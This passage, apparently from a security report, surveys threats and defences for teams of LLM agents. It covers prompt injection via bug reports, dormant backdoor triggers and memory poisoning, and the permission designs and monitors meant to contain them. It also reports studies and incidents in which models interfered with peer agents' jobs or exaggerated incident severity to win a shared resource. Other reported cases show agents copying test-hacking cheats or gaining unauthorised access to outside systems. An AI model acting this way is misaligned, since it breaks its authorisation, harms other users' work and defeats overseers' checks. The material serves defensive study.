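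Permissions can be out of date too. An OpenClaw child keeps the rules that applied to the person who requested it at the time the child started, even if an administrator later changes them. Current restrictions on the agent, its sandbox and subagents in general still apply. An administrator who tightens a permission therefore needs to know whether it is one of the rules fixed at the start, or start a new child.

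A subagent that reviews a compromised parent's work may inherit the compromise. Hermes has a review command that starts a separate subagent to examine the parent's recent work. The reviewer receives the last ten messages between user and agent, with instructions to judge the work by the conventions of any skills (instruction files for types of task) the parent had loaded. If an attacker had altered one of those files, the reviewer could approve harmful work because it matched the altered instructions.

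The safest response is to stop the subagents along with their parent. Resetting an OpenClaw conversation cancels its unfinished subagents, and the reset reports a failure if it can't cancel them all. But Li and colleagues found that, in the coding tools they tested, a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around a program rather than the program itself, so the tool may report that it has stopped the task while the program keeps running. Hermes normally ends a subagent's background programs when the subagent finishes, but the subagent can first hand up to three of them to its parent.

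After stopping the coder at 9:10, the developer therefore still has to check the operating system for programs it left running, replace any keys it could read, and inspect the files it changed. Restarting from a saved conversation could bring the problem back. All three coding tools that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user.

### Copying less and revoking the rest

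Cai and colleagues propose two remedies for memory, in addition to a registry that would limit each agent's tools and its power to stop others. The first copies only the parts of memory that suit the child's role. The framework would divide the parent's memory into segments and label each one by sensitivity, for example as public, local to a task, or privileged. A child would receive only the segments within its role's clearance:

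$$m(b) = \{\, s \in m(a) : \ell(s) \sqsubseteq \rho(b) \,\}$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the label on segment $s$, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more sensitive than the role allows". On the laptop, a new web reader might receive the address of the bug tracker but not a note about the release keys.

The result depends entirely on correct labels, and Cai and colleagues leave the labelling to future work. If a compromised agent labels its own memories, the attacker can choose labels that let every child read them. Even correct labels can fail to stop an injection, because they show who may read a text, not whether its source can be trusted. Anyone can read the hostile bug report, so its correct label would be "public", and the framework would copy it to every child.

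The labels therefore need to record where each segment came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that pass their memory to successors, recommends filtering inherited memory by provenance and purpose as well as by access rules. Without a filter, an attacker can plant poisoned memory once and have it pass from one generation to the next. Provenance labels would let the developer keep text by strangers out of a coder's inherited memory. They would be harder to maintain once an agent had summarised a stranger's report, since the framework would have to carry the stranger's label over to the summary.

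The second remedy, for copies that already exist, is a shared log that the parent and its children would be able to add to but not edit. When the parent withdraws a segment, the framework records the withdrawal and its time. Before a child uses a copied item, it checks the log to see whether the parent has withdrawn the source segment since the child copied it. In the example, the coder would find the 9:10 entry and know to disregard the hostile note that it copied at 9:05.

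Cai and colleagues say that the withdrawn text becomes "inert". That is too strong if the text stays in the child's conversation, because the model would still read it and might obey. A hijacked child might also skip the check. The paper suggests a stronger version in which the framework performs the check and rejects any action based on outdated information. This requires the framework to know which segments an action was based on, which is difficult when the model has combined them.

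An agent's memory system can record that a policy was withdrawn and still return it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked ordinary questions about the subject, using nine scenarios and nine models. No system enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded the withdrawal, one recorded it but hid it from the application, and others showed it but returned the old policy anyway.

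Two systems returned both policies, one of them only after the researchers changed a setting. Both systems ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. No attacker had written any of the records, so checking their origin would not have helped.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each record as the agent retrieves it and withholds any that are no longer valid. The guard works if the system shows that a record was withdrawn, or if the old and new records plainly contradict each other. It would let through a hostile note that nobody has withdrawn and that contradicts no other record. Cai and colleagues' log has the same limit. The parent also controls that log, so a parent that is still compromised could leave the hostile note in force and withdraw the developer's safety rules.

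## Why the attacker need not come from outside

A stranger's bug report can lead an agent to harm the developer's laptop, but so can a supplier, a colleague, another agent or the agent's own efforts to finish its task. In the experiments on outdated memory, agents sometimes took unsafe actions even though nobody had attacked them.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the risks into three groups: hostile data fed to a model during training or use, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and models that may threaten security even though nobody has tampered with them. A model in the third group might, for instance, satisfy the letter of its goal in a way nobody wanted. NIST says in its summary of the notice that models may do this "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes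 lists of common software risks, also lists rogue agents separately from poisoned memory and forged messages in its top ten risks for agents.

For a team of agents it helps to add colleagues and peer agents, which makes five origins.

| Origin | Example on the laptop | Does it take an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile content | The web reader obeys an instruction in a bug report | Usually, though a colleague could also plant the text |
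| A tampered component or model | The coder uses a plug-in that contains a hidden rule | No. A supplier or a colleague could have added the rule |
| The agent's own pursuit of its goal | One coder stops another coder's tests to get ahead | No |
| An insider who shapes the agent's options | A colleague edits the list of suggested actions in the coder's prompt | No |
| Influence from peer agents | One coder copies another's forbidden shortcut from the shared notes | No |

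The prompt-injection experiments described earlier all involve hostile content. At the other extreme, a coding agent that stops a rival agent's tests causes the rival to lose work, but it may not count as compromised, since it is still working for its own user.

### Dormant rules in tampered components

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers agents that behave normally until some event activates a hidden rule. Matsuoka calls this scenario "Order 66", after the command in the Star Wars films that turns a trusted army against the people it protects. The paper analyses published work and contains no new experiments.

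In simplified form, an agent with a latent compromise chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$p(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the trigger, and the situation includes the user's request, retrieved documents, stored memory and the surrounding software. The trigger might be a rare phrase, a date, the name of a tool or two ordinary topics that appear together. Nobody can test every combination. Testing the model in a chat window also reveals little about what it will do with different tools and a different memory.

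The rule may be in the model's weights, or it may be in a memory store, a plug-in, a tool's description or a settings file while the model itself is unaltered. Matsuoka lists people who could put it there, including the model's original developer, anyone who later fine-tunes the model, the maintainer of a plug-in and whoever configures the agent. The victim may have chosen to trust any of them. The person who plants the rule may not be the one who triggers it, and the trigger may come months later.

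Suppose the coder's plug-in contains a rule to delete the project's backups whenever a bug report mentions two particular topics. Someone could trigger the rule with an honest report and never know. A filter that searched the report for instructions would find none, and deleting the report would leave the rule in place.

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of such an attack, from controlled experiments through confirmed incidents to hypotheses. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps in laboratories, often with high success rates. But as of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that went all the way from a dormant rule to coordinated destruction. Multiplying the success rates of the separate experiments would not give a valid estimate for the whole attack, because the experiments used different models and conditions. The full scenario is credible,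 but nobody can currently give a useful estimate of its probability.

The paper also uses invented numbers to show how a rule could spread between two kinds of agent. A rule keeps spreading if each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average. In Matsuoka's example, neither kind spreads the rule fast enough to sustain it alone, but transmission between the two raises the overall growth factor to 1.092. Restricting outside connections and stored memory lowers it to 0.381. In a team like the developer's, a check on messages between coders could therefore look sufficient while the web readers and coders kept reinfecting each other.

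### Agents that overstep to reach their own goals

A tampered plug-in at least has a culprit. Kanchi studied agents in a setting with no injection, no stolen credentials and no instruction to interfere with anyone. The study distinguishes between what a system lets an agent do and what someone has assigned it to do. If $P$ is the set of permitted actions and $D$ is the assigned part of it, an agent oversteps when it changes another agent's work through an action in

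$$P \setminus D$$

meaning one that is permitted but not assigned. This gap is usually large, because organisations set permissions by job role and change them slowly, while assignments may change every hour.

Eight models took part in two simulated workplaces. In the release pipeline mentioned earlier, two agents each have a software release to finish by round 12, and they share a limited pool of machines. An agent that plays well can finish by round 9 or 10. An agent can hold back the other only by cancelling or restarting its jobs.

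Kanchi could make the agents compete by changing how they were rewarded:

$$R_i = (1-\lambda)\,S_i + \lambda\left(50 + \frac{S_i - S_j}{2}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the agent's own score, $S_j$ is the other agent's score, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of competition. At $\lambda = 0$, only the agent's own score counts. At $\lambda = 1$, an agent that scores 0 while its opponent scores 100 gets a reward of 0. If it wrecks the opponent's release, both score 0 and the agent's reward rises to 50, even though its own release is no closer to completion.

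The main experiment independently varied three things: whether the reward was competitive, whether the prompt listed the other agent's jobs among the possible actions, and whether the prompt stated what interfering would achieve. Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each of the eight combinations on each of the three models whose reasoning was readable.

| Reward | Action in the prompt | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
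|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed (four cells) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The figures count the episodes, out of 52, in which an agent interfered. Permission was the same throughout, so it can't explain the differences. Under competition, stating the payoff made a statistically clear difference for all three models, whereas competition without a stated payoff made a clear difference only for Sonnet 4.5. In 347 of the 396 cases of interference in this environment, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing against the other agent in its reasoning, and in 196 it wrote out the calculation.

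Listing an action on a menu beside its reward comes close to suggesting it, so the 52 out of 52 is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had to think of sabotage by itself. The zeros in the top row are more relevant to that. They are reassuring, though less so for GLM-5, which returned no text in 28 to 35% of calls in two of those cells. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, even though simulations showed that it could, so the agents were not abandoning an honest route that was working.

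The second workplace was a queue of security incidents, where two agents each had to resolve one incident before a deadline and needed the same escalation slot. An early version tested six models with only ten episodes per condition. When the action was listed and its effect stated, DeepSeek interfered in all ten episodes, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 in nine, Mistral Large 3 in at least six and Qwen3-Coder in three. GPT-6 Astra never interfered, but it returned no text on almost every call, so this isn't evidence of restraint. Kanchi writes that no model interfered when the action wasn't listed, but the table shows one such episode, for GLM-5. Listing the action therefore had a very strong influence in these tests, but it may not be required for interference.

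Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 episodes, but 20 of those came from the condition in which the action wasn't listed, where other models hardly ever interfered either. Each newer model had only ten episodes in the incident queue's most tempting condition, and zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested. Still, Sonnet 4.5 interfered nine times out of ten in the same condition, so the improvement is probably real.

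The newer models' reasons for refusing are less reassuring than the refusals themselves. About 88% of the refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned that the job belonged to somebody else. An agent that refuses because it foresees harm might still overstep when it doesn't foresee any.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found overstepping in a much broader set of tasks. Its benchmark contains 286 tasks based on real incidents. Four models attempted each task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, and they exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than malicious injections did. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference, but asking the user before finishing could help. The agents overstepped about as often when it did no direct harm as when it did, so a test that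 checks only for damage will miss many cases. The tasks deliberately put agents under pressure, so 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

AI companies have also seen this outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the same month that its models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Both companies were deliberately testing models with reduced safeguards, and no outside attacker was directing the models.

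### An insider who edits the options

If a list of suggested actions can change what an agent does, whoever controls the list has power over the agent. The insider in Kanchi's threat model controls only how the prompt or framework presents the available actions, and cannot change the task, the rewards or the permissions. This insider could add other agents' jobs to the list and describe the change as a convenience. Access controls would record no refusal, because every action was already permitted, and the log would show one agent sabotaging another.

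Kanchi calls this "attribution laundering" because the harm looks like a model's misbehaviour and the insider's edit looks like routine maintenance. The experiment supports the mechanism, at least for the older models, but it had no human insider trying to escape notice, so it does not show how often such an edit would get past a colleague's review.

Carelessness could produce the same result. A framework might by default list everything an agent can do, and a manager might reward agents for beating one another. On the developer's laptop, anyone who can change the agents' prompt files can also edit the options listed there. That includes a hijacked coding agent if its shell can access those files, which would give an outsider an insider's position.

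### Cheating that spreads between agents

A bad example can also come from another agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents that could see one another's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

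The experiments are relevant to the threat model because they show how one agent breaking a rule can lead another to break it too. This kind of cheating is not itself an attack on a host. The agents worked on private copies of the task with five narrow tools, and the worst result was bad code.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record when it was left out.

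Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, most agents cheated too. To measure the effect directly, Vaid planted an accepted cheat in some records and left it out of others. With one in the record, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without it. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

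Catching the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. The record of a rejected cheat still contains a method that passes the test. Vaid suggests removing rejected work from the record, but nobody has yet tested this in this setting.

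Warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's unlabelled cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Other results also suggest that the habit depends on what the agent can currently read. Seeing an accepted cheat on one problem raised the cheating rate on the next problem in the same conversation to 70%, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent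 took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

These results come mostly from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's count. Vaid counts an agent again in each round. He warns against ranking developers on this evidence, because Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

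On the developer's laptop, a coder might make a failing test pass by hard-coding the expected answer, and the orchestrator might record the bug as fixed. A second coder that reads the record could learn that this is how the team fixes bugs, and the likely result is a faulty library. It is an open question whether agents would as readily copy a teammate that broke a rule against reading files outside the project folder. The purpose of that rule is more obvious, and a passing test wouldn't make the breach look approved.

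Agents can also pass on goals. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied how an idea can spread when one agent persuades others through ordinary, open messages. The agents saved the idea in files, so it survived when their conversations were reset. It did not spread to agents that researchers had explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. In the experiment, someone had put the idea into the first agent's instructions. Nobody had planted a goal in OpenAI's July incident, but the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns of behaviour that contributed to it.

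### Whether limits work whatever the cause

A permission check blocks a forbidden action regardless of why the agent chose it. If the web reader has no access to the mailbox, it can't read the mail, whether it is following instructions in a bug report, following a plug-in's hidden rule, or just trying to be thorough. This is the main reason to limit authority in a system where harm has so many possible origins.

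In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested the permission check separately from the model's choice of action. Comparing a run under broad permissions with a run under narrow ones can mislead, because the agent may ask to delete a file in one run and to read it in the other. Hagverdiyev let the model choose once, then submitted the identical request under both kinds of permission, resetting the files and accounts each time. The experiment covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, with five small models.

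After reading hostile text, the models made 2,054 requests for something outside their task. With broad permissions, 1,649 of those requests succeeded and the rest failed for unrelated reasons. With permissions limited to the task, none succeeded, and no legitimate request was refused. The requests were the same in both cases, so the models were equally compromised.

These zeros follow largely from the definitions. Hagverdiyev counts an action as harmful if it is outside the task's authority and the system carries it out, and the narrow permissions block exactly the actions outside that authority. A person had also written the correct limits for every task in advance. The experiment confirms that the check worked and did not block permitted requests, but it doesn't establish that the limits would contain every kind of harm.

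Kanchi's defence test comes closer to that because it also measured what happened to the other agent. Kanchi used a revised incident queue in which both agents could meet their deadlines, and ran 40 episodes for each of three models under each arrangement. The two defences were the monitor mentioned earlier, which enforces each agent's assignment, and a smaller model that judged each action beforehand.

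| Model | Interfered, no defence | Peer missed its deadline, no defence | Peer missed its deadline, monitor | Peer missed its deadline, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Both defences stopped all the interference, though the monitor did so by construction. The fall in missed deadlines is the more useful finding because it shows that the limits didn't just move the harm elsewhere. With the monitor, both agents finished in all 40 episodes for every model, compared with only 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without it. The monitor required no extra model calls, while the judge made 10 to 30 per episode.

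The one missed deadline under the judge occurred because an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident. Each agent was allowed to set this severity, and the queue gave the escalation slot to the most severe incident, so an agent could take the slot from its peer without touching the peer's incident. Neither defence could block the exaggeration, because both checked only whose incident the action named. Kanchi reports five such exaggerations in the defended episodes.

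Limits work whatever the cause, except when the cause is in the part of the system that sets or enforces them. A tampered framework could skip the check, and an insider who writes the policy could make it too broad. Kanchi's insider had no such power, and Hagverdiyev's attacker could not interfere with the service that checked permissions. Those assumptions are optimistic for a supplier or an administrator. The developer would need to get the monitor from a different source than the plug-ins it restrains, and have a second person review changes to its policy.

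Even where the limits hold, the cause of the problem affects how it can be detected. A filter for hostile text would have found nothing in Kanchi's episodes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes an agent with legitimate access and misaligned goals as a "synthetic insider threat" that can gather data and credentials through individually permitted steps. Detecting such an agent requires comparing its actions with its assignment or examining many steps together.

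Repair depends on the cause even more. If the coder wipes a folder it was allowed to change, the developer can restore the folder without knowing why the coder wiped it, but needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat. Depending on the cause, the developer may have to delete a bug report and every copy of it, replace a plug-in, undo an edit to the prompt, clear the shared notes or rewrite the coder's goal.

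In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, still described an operational failure but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better isolation and monitoring address the operational failure. To address the alignment problems, Anthropic is also examining training tasks that reward cheating, which no change to a test environment would have fixed.

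Responsibility is even harder to determine from an ordinary log. If one coding agent stopped another's tests, the developer would see the same entry whether an outsider, a colleague or nobody had prompted the agent to do it. Keeping a dated copy of each agent's prompt, tool list and inherited memory would at least let an investigator distinguish an edited tool list from a planted instruction.

Kanchi also did not test agents that study a defence and plan around it, as a deliberate adversary would. The five exaggerations show how often agents happened upon a gap while pursuing something else. An attacker who knew about the gap would aim for it every time. The email assistant resisted a fixed set of attacks but not the adapted ones, which is a reason not to read too much into a low rate that nobody was trying to raise.

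But a sound monitor permits the same actions however the attacker adapts, so adaptation pushes the attacker towards permitted actions with harmful effects. Many of those, like the severity rating, rely on the agent's own account of its work. The developer can close some of these gaps by getting that information from another source. For the coder, this means running the library's tests outside the coder's environment and including some it has never seen. To prevent cheating, Vaid likewise recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

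## How to limit each agent to what its task needs

A permission check can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down. The developer's list gives the coder five privileges. One of them, running shell commands, could mean anything from starting a single test to deleting the whole project, so it gives the check very little basis for refusing a harmful command.

### Six things to limit

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent can see, the calls it makes, the arguments of those calls, the data they return, and the authority the agent hands to other agents. The paper separately discusses how long access should last. The table applies all six limits to the laptop.

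| Limit | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model knows about | The mailer sees an email tool but no browser or shell |
| Permitted calls | Whether the current step calls for the tool | The mailer can send only after the coder has finished |
| Arguments | Which file, address or amount | The mailer can write only to a fixed list of colleagues |
| Returned data | How much of the result goes back to the model | The coder sees which tests failed, without any keys that appear in the log |
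| Onward delegation | What the agent can hand on, and how far down | The orchestrator can start a second coder, which can't start agents of its own |
| Duration | When the permission ends | The mailer's permission ends after one message |

Limiting the arguments an agent can pass to a tool can greatly reduce the harm it can do if hijacked. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and a subagent tries to charge $847 to the user's card. Permission to use the payment tool would cover any purchase at any price. If the permission covers only that flight, up to $1,500, a hijacked subagent can spend far less money on fewer things.

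*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that anything an agent can read may also leave in its model's output. Limiting the data returned to an agent therefore also limits what it can disclose. Returned data are easy to overlook because reading seems harmless.

It is hard to limit an agent's access to the duration of its task, because access tokens expire at a set time. A token with an hour left still works after the agent has finished the job. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, after the user has changed the instructions or the agent has read something hostile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines the blast radius as everything one compromise can affect before the system requires a new authorisation decision. By that definition, requiring decisions more often reduces the blast radius even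 if the agent's privileges stay the same.

### Why the decision has to sit outside the model

If the developer sets the six limits only in each agent's instructions, a hostile bug report could cause the agent that reads it to ignore them.

Training helps, and Surapani and colleagues recommend it as a first filter, but it can't guarantee compliance. They add that an outside check is useful even without an attacker, because training can teach agents to game whatever measure it rewards. An agent's own sense of its goal is therefore a poor guide to what its user has authorised.

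In one of their examples, a monitor outside the agent checks each action a calendar assistant tries to take. A user asks the assistant to summarise the week's meetings, but one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The hijacked assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send an email. The monitor blocks both actions because the user's request covered only reading that week's calendar, so it doesn't need to detect that the invitation is hostile.

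Putting the check somewhere else could change the result. At the email service, the login is valid and the address is external, so a check there can't distinguish this message from one the user asked for. A check in the software that coordinates the agents can trace the request to an invitation, but a subagent might bypass that check when it calls the email tool. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points. On the laptop, the coordinating software could compare each call with the task, while operating-system limits and a network proxy catch anything that bypasses it.

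### DelegateGuard, from request to cancellation

Tran-Truong and colleagues combine most of these limits in a system called DelegateGuard. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator hands the formatting to a worker agent. The contract contains a hostile clause with an instruction for the worker to first send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address.

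Before any agent starts, a trusted program called the adapter turns the user's request into a grant:

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle$$

The table explains each symbol and shows the grants for the two agents. The depths are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Orchestrator's grant | Worker's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Holder, the only agent that may use the grant | Orchestrator | Worker |
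| $p$ | Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| $L$ | Labels of the data the holder may handle | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| $O$ | Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| $S$ | Sinks, meaning the places data may go | The reply to the user, internal destinations | The reply to the user |
| $d$ | Levels of delegation still allowed | 1 | 0 |
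| $r$ | Whether the grant has lost its force | No | No |

In the prototype, the adapter fills in a template for each kind of task, so no language model chooses the limits. The software that fetches the data also labels it. An email connector, for instance, marks a private thread as private before any agent sees it. By default, unlabelled data can't leave the system, and a new outside destination requires the user's confirmation or a rule from the organisation.

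The orchestrator then asks the monitor to create the worker's grant. Writing the worker's values with a prime, the monitor agrees only if

$$p' \preceq p,\quad L' \subseteq L,\quad O' \subseteq O,\quad S' \subseteq S,\quad d' < d$$

This is the attenuation rule, where $\preceq$ means "the same as, or part of" and $\subseteq$ means "contains nothing outside". The orchestrator's grant must also still be active, with a depth above zero. The depth has to fall with each delegation, so a chain of delegation can't go on forever. If a hijacked orchestrator tried to add the outside address to the worker's destinations, the monitor would refuse to create the grant.

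Once the worker is running, the monitor checks everything it tries to do with data. A proposed action $a$ has an actor $h_a$, a purpose $p_a$, an operation $o_a$, a destination $s_a$ and a set of labels $L_a$ for the data it would move. The monitor allows the action only if

$$h_a = h,\quad p_a \preceq p,\quad o_a \in O,\quad L_a \subseteq L,\quad s_a \in S$$

and every grant in the chain, back to the user's original one, is still active. The sign $\in$ means "is one of". Suppose the worker obeys the hostile clause. It holds the grant, transmitting is one of its operations, and it is allowed to handle the confidential text. But the outside address isn't in $S$, and one failed condition is enough for a refusal. The worker could lie about its purpose, but the other conditions would still apply.

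If the user cancels the task, the monitor revokes the orchestrator's grant and every grant derived from it. Many frameworks queue unfinished work, so a worker may start after the user has cancelled. Its first request then fails, even if the worker hasn't received notice of the cancellation. Revocation can't undo what a worker has already done or stop programs it left running.

The design depends on the adapter, because if a template allows too much, the monitor will too. The monitor also controls only what passes through it, so Tran-Truong and colleagues call for network limits to stop agents from opening connections of their own. The prototype has no expiry time, but they say a deployment could add one as another condition.

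As in Hermes, attenuation would require the developer's orchestrator to have shell access before it could grant that access to the coder. The developer could avoid this by having the trusted adapter issue a separate original grant to each of the four agents. The orchestrator could then assign work to the coder without having shell access itself. But the four grants would have no common ancestor, so cancelling the morning's work would mean revoking each one separately. The orchestrator also couldn't create a grant for an extra coder and would have to request one from the adapter.

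### Registries, roles and predictions

Cai and colleagues base privileges on roles. When a parent agent starts a child, it records in a central registry which tools the child's role allows and what powers the child has over other agents. The framework checks every call against the registry and refuses any that the child's entry doesn't allow. The power to stop an agent applies to a named target, so a coder could stop a subagent it had started but not the coder working beside it. As in DelegateGuard, a parent can't grant a privilege it doesn't hold.

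No one can change either set after the child has started, so an attacker can't widen them. But a coder that turns out to need another tool has to be replaced by a new agent. The registry is also coarser than DelegateGuard. Every coder gets the same tools whichever bug it is fixing, and the basic check doesn't consider what data a call would move or where. If the role includes a shell, the registry approves the use of the shell without checking the command, which is left to other defences. Registration is also a weak point, because the parent registers the child. A hijacked orchestrator that held the coder's tools could register a new web reader as a coder.

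Companies already give staff permissions by role, and many give their agents the same ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) treats the role's permissions as the most an agent can have and narrows them for each task. In the test company, each department's maximum set is drawn from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. A small language model, separate from the agent, reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. Riskier permissions require higher scores, from 0.4 for the safest to 0.8 for the riskiest in the recommended setting.

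Noyan then removes dangerous combinations of permissions. A task that can read the database can't make web requests, except in the data department, where company policy lets analysts fetch outside figures. This rule works best when it blocks an agent only if it tries to use both permissions during the task. Most ceilings include permissions that a particular task will never use, so removing one of a pair in advance can block legitimate work. Enforcing the rule during the task avoids most of that, though Noyan hasn't tested this version.

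Predicted permissions fit the task more closely than a role can, but the model may predict too many, which gives an attacker more to use, or too few, which makes the task fail or sends it back to a person. At the recommended setting, about a fifth of the test tasks lacked a permission they needed. The model predicts from an ordinary text description of the task, and Noyan acknowledges that it will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with that description. In a team of agents, the model should therefore read the developer's own request rather than the orchestrator's assignment to the coder, because a hijacked orchestrator could describe a task that needed every permission.

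A task that changes midway is a problem for all these designs. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and predicting again which privileges it needs, which is secure but loses everything the agent has learned.

The developer's agents do the same job every morning, so a short handwritten template for each agent is probably the best choice. Nothing in a bug report can change the template. Predicting what each task needs becomes worth the risk of errors when tasks vary too much for anyone to write templates.

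### Calculating the web reader's reach

If all four agents run under the developer's account with the same full set of tools, a hijacked web reader can use all 12 privileges on the laptop. Separate grants for each agent, enforced by the system, would limit it to its own two privileges, writing to the shared notes (3) and fetching public web pages (4).

The fall from 12 to 2 does not include what the web reader can get other agents to do. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example. An agent that handles messages receives a text with instructions to ask a second agent, which manages the phone's settings, to uninstall Slack. The first agent has no tool for removing apps, but it passes on the request, and the second agent tries to carry it out. A check outside both models blocks the attempt.

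Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to count such indirect effects. The "effective autonomy" of an agent $U$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V:\; U \leadsto^{*} V} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions granted to agent $V$, and $U \leadsto^{*} V$ means $V is either $U$ itself or an agent that $U$ can influence, directly or through other agents. The large union sign denotes the combined set, with each action listed once.

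One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads. The web reader writes to the shared notes, and the orchestrator, coder and mailer all read them. Combining the four agents' privileges, in the order web reader, orchestrator, coder and mailer, gives

$$\{3,4\} \cup \{1,2,3\} \cup \{2,3,5,6,7\} \cup \{2,8\} = \{1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8\}$$

The web reader can therefore reach eight privileges. The other four, which include access to the developer's mailbox and keys, are out of reach only because no agent holds them. If the coder's shell runs without restrictions under the developer's account, those four become reachable again.

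| Arrangement | Privileges the web reader can use itself | Privileges within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| One account and one set of tools for all four agents | 12 | 12 |
| Separate grants, but an unrestricted shell for the coder | 2 | 12 |
| Separate grants, all enforced | 2 | 8 |

The web reader's own list is the same in the last two rows. Someone who reviewed the agents one at a time could approve that list as suitably narrow, even though an attacker could still use a hostile bug report to reach the developer's cloud keys.

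Parisel also counts direct messages between agents in both directions, because an agent that only receives assignments still sends back results, which can carry hostile text. The mailer can't write to the shared notes, so its reach would be two privileges if Parisel counted only the notes. Including its replies to the orchestrator raises that to eight.

Eight is a worst case, because the coder may refuse a bad request or misunderstand it, and Parisel doesn't claim that influence amounts to control. The count treats every privilege as equally dangerous, although emailing a fixed list of colleagues is much safer than running commands. Noyan's measure allows for this by weighting permissions 3, 2 or 1 according to risk. The count also doesn't fall if the developer narrows a channel without closing it. It is most useful for finding the connections that need a closer look.

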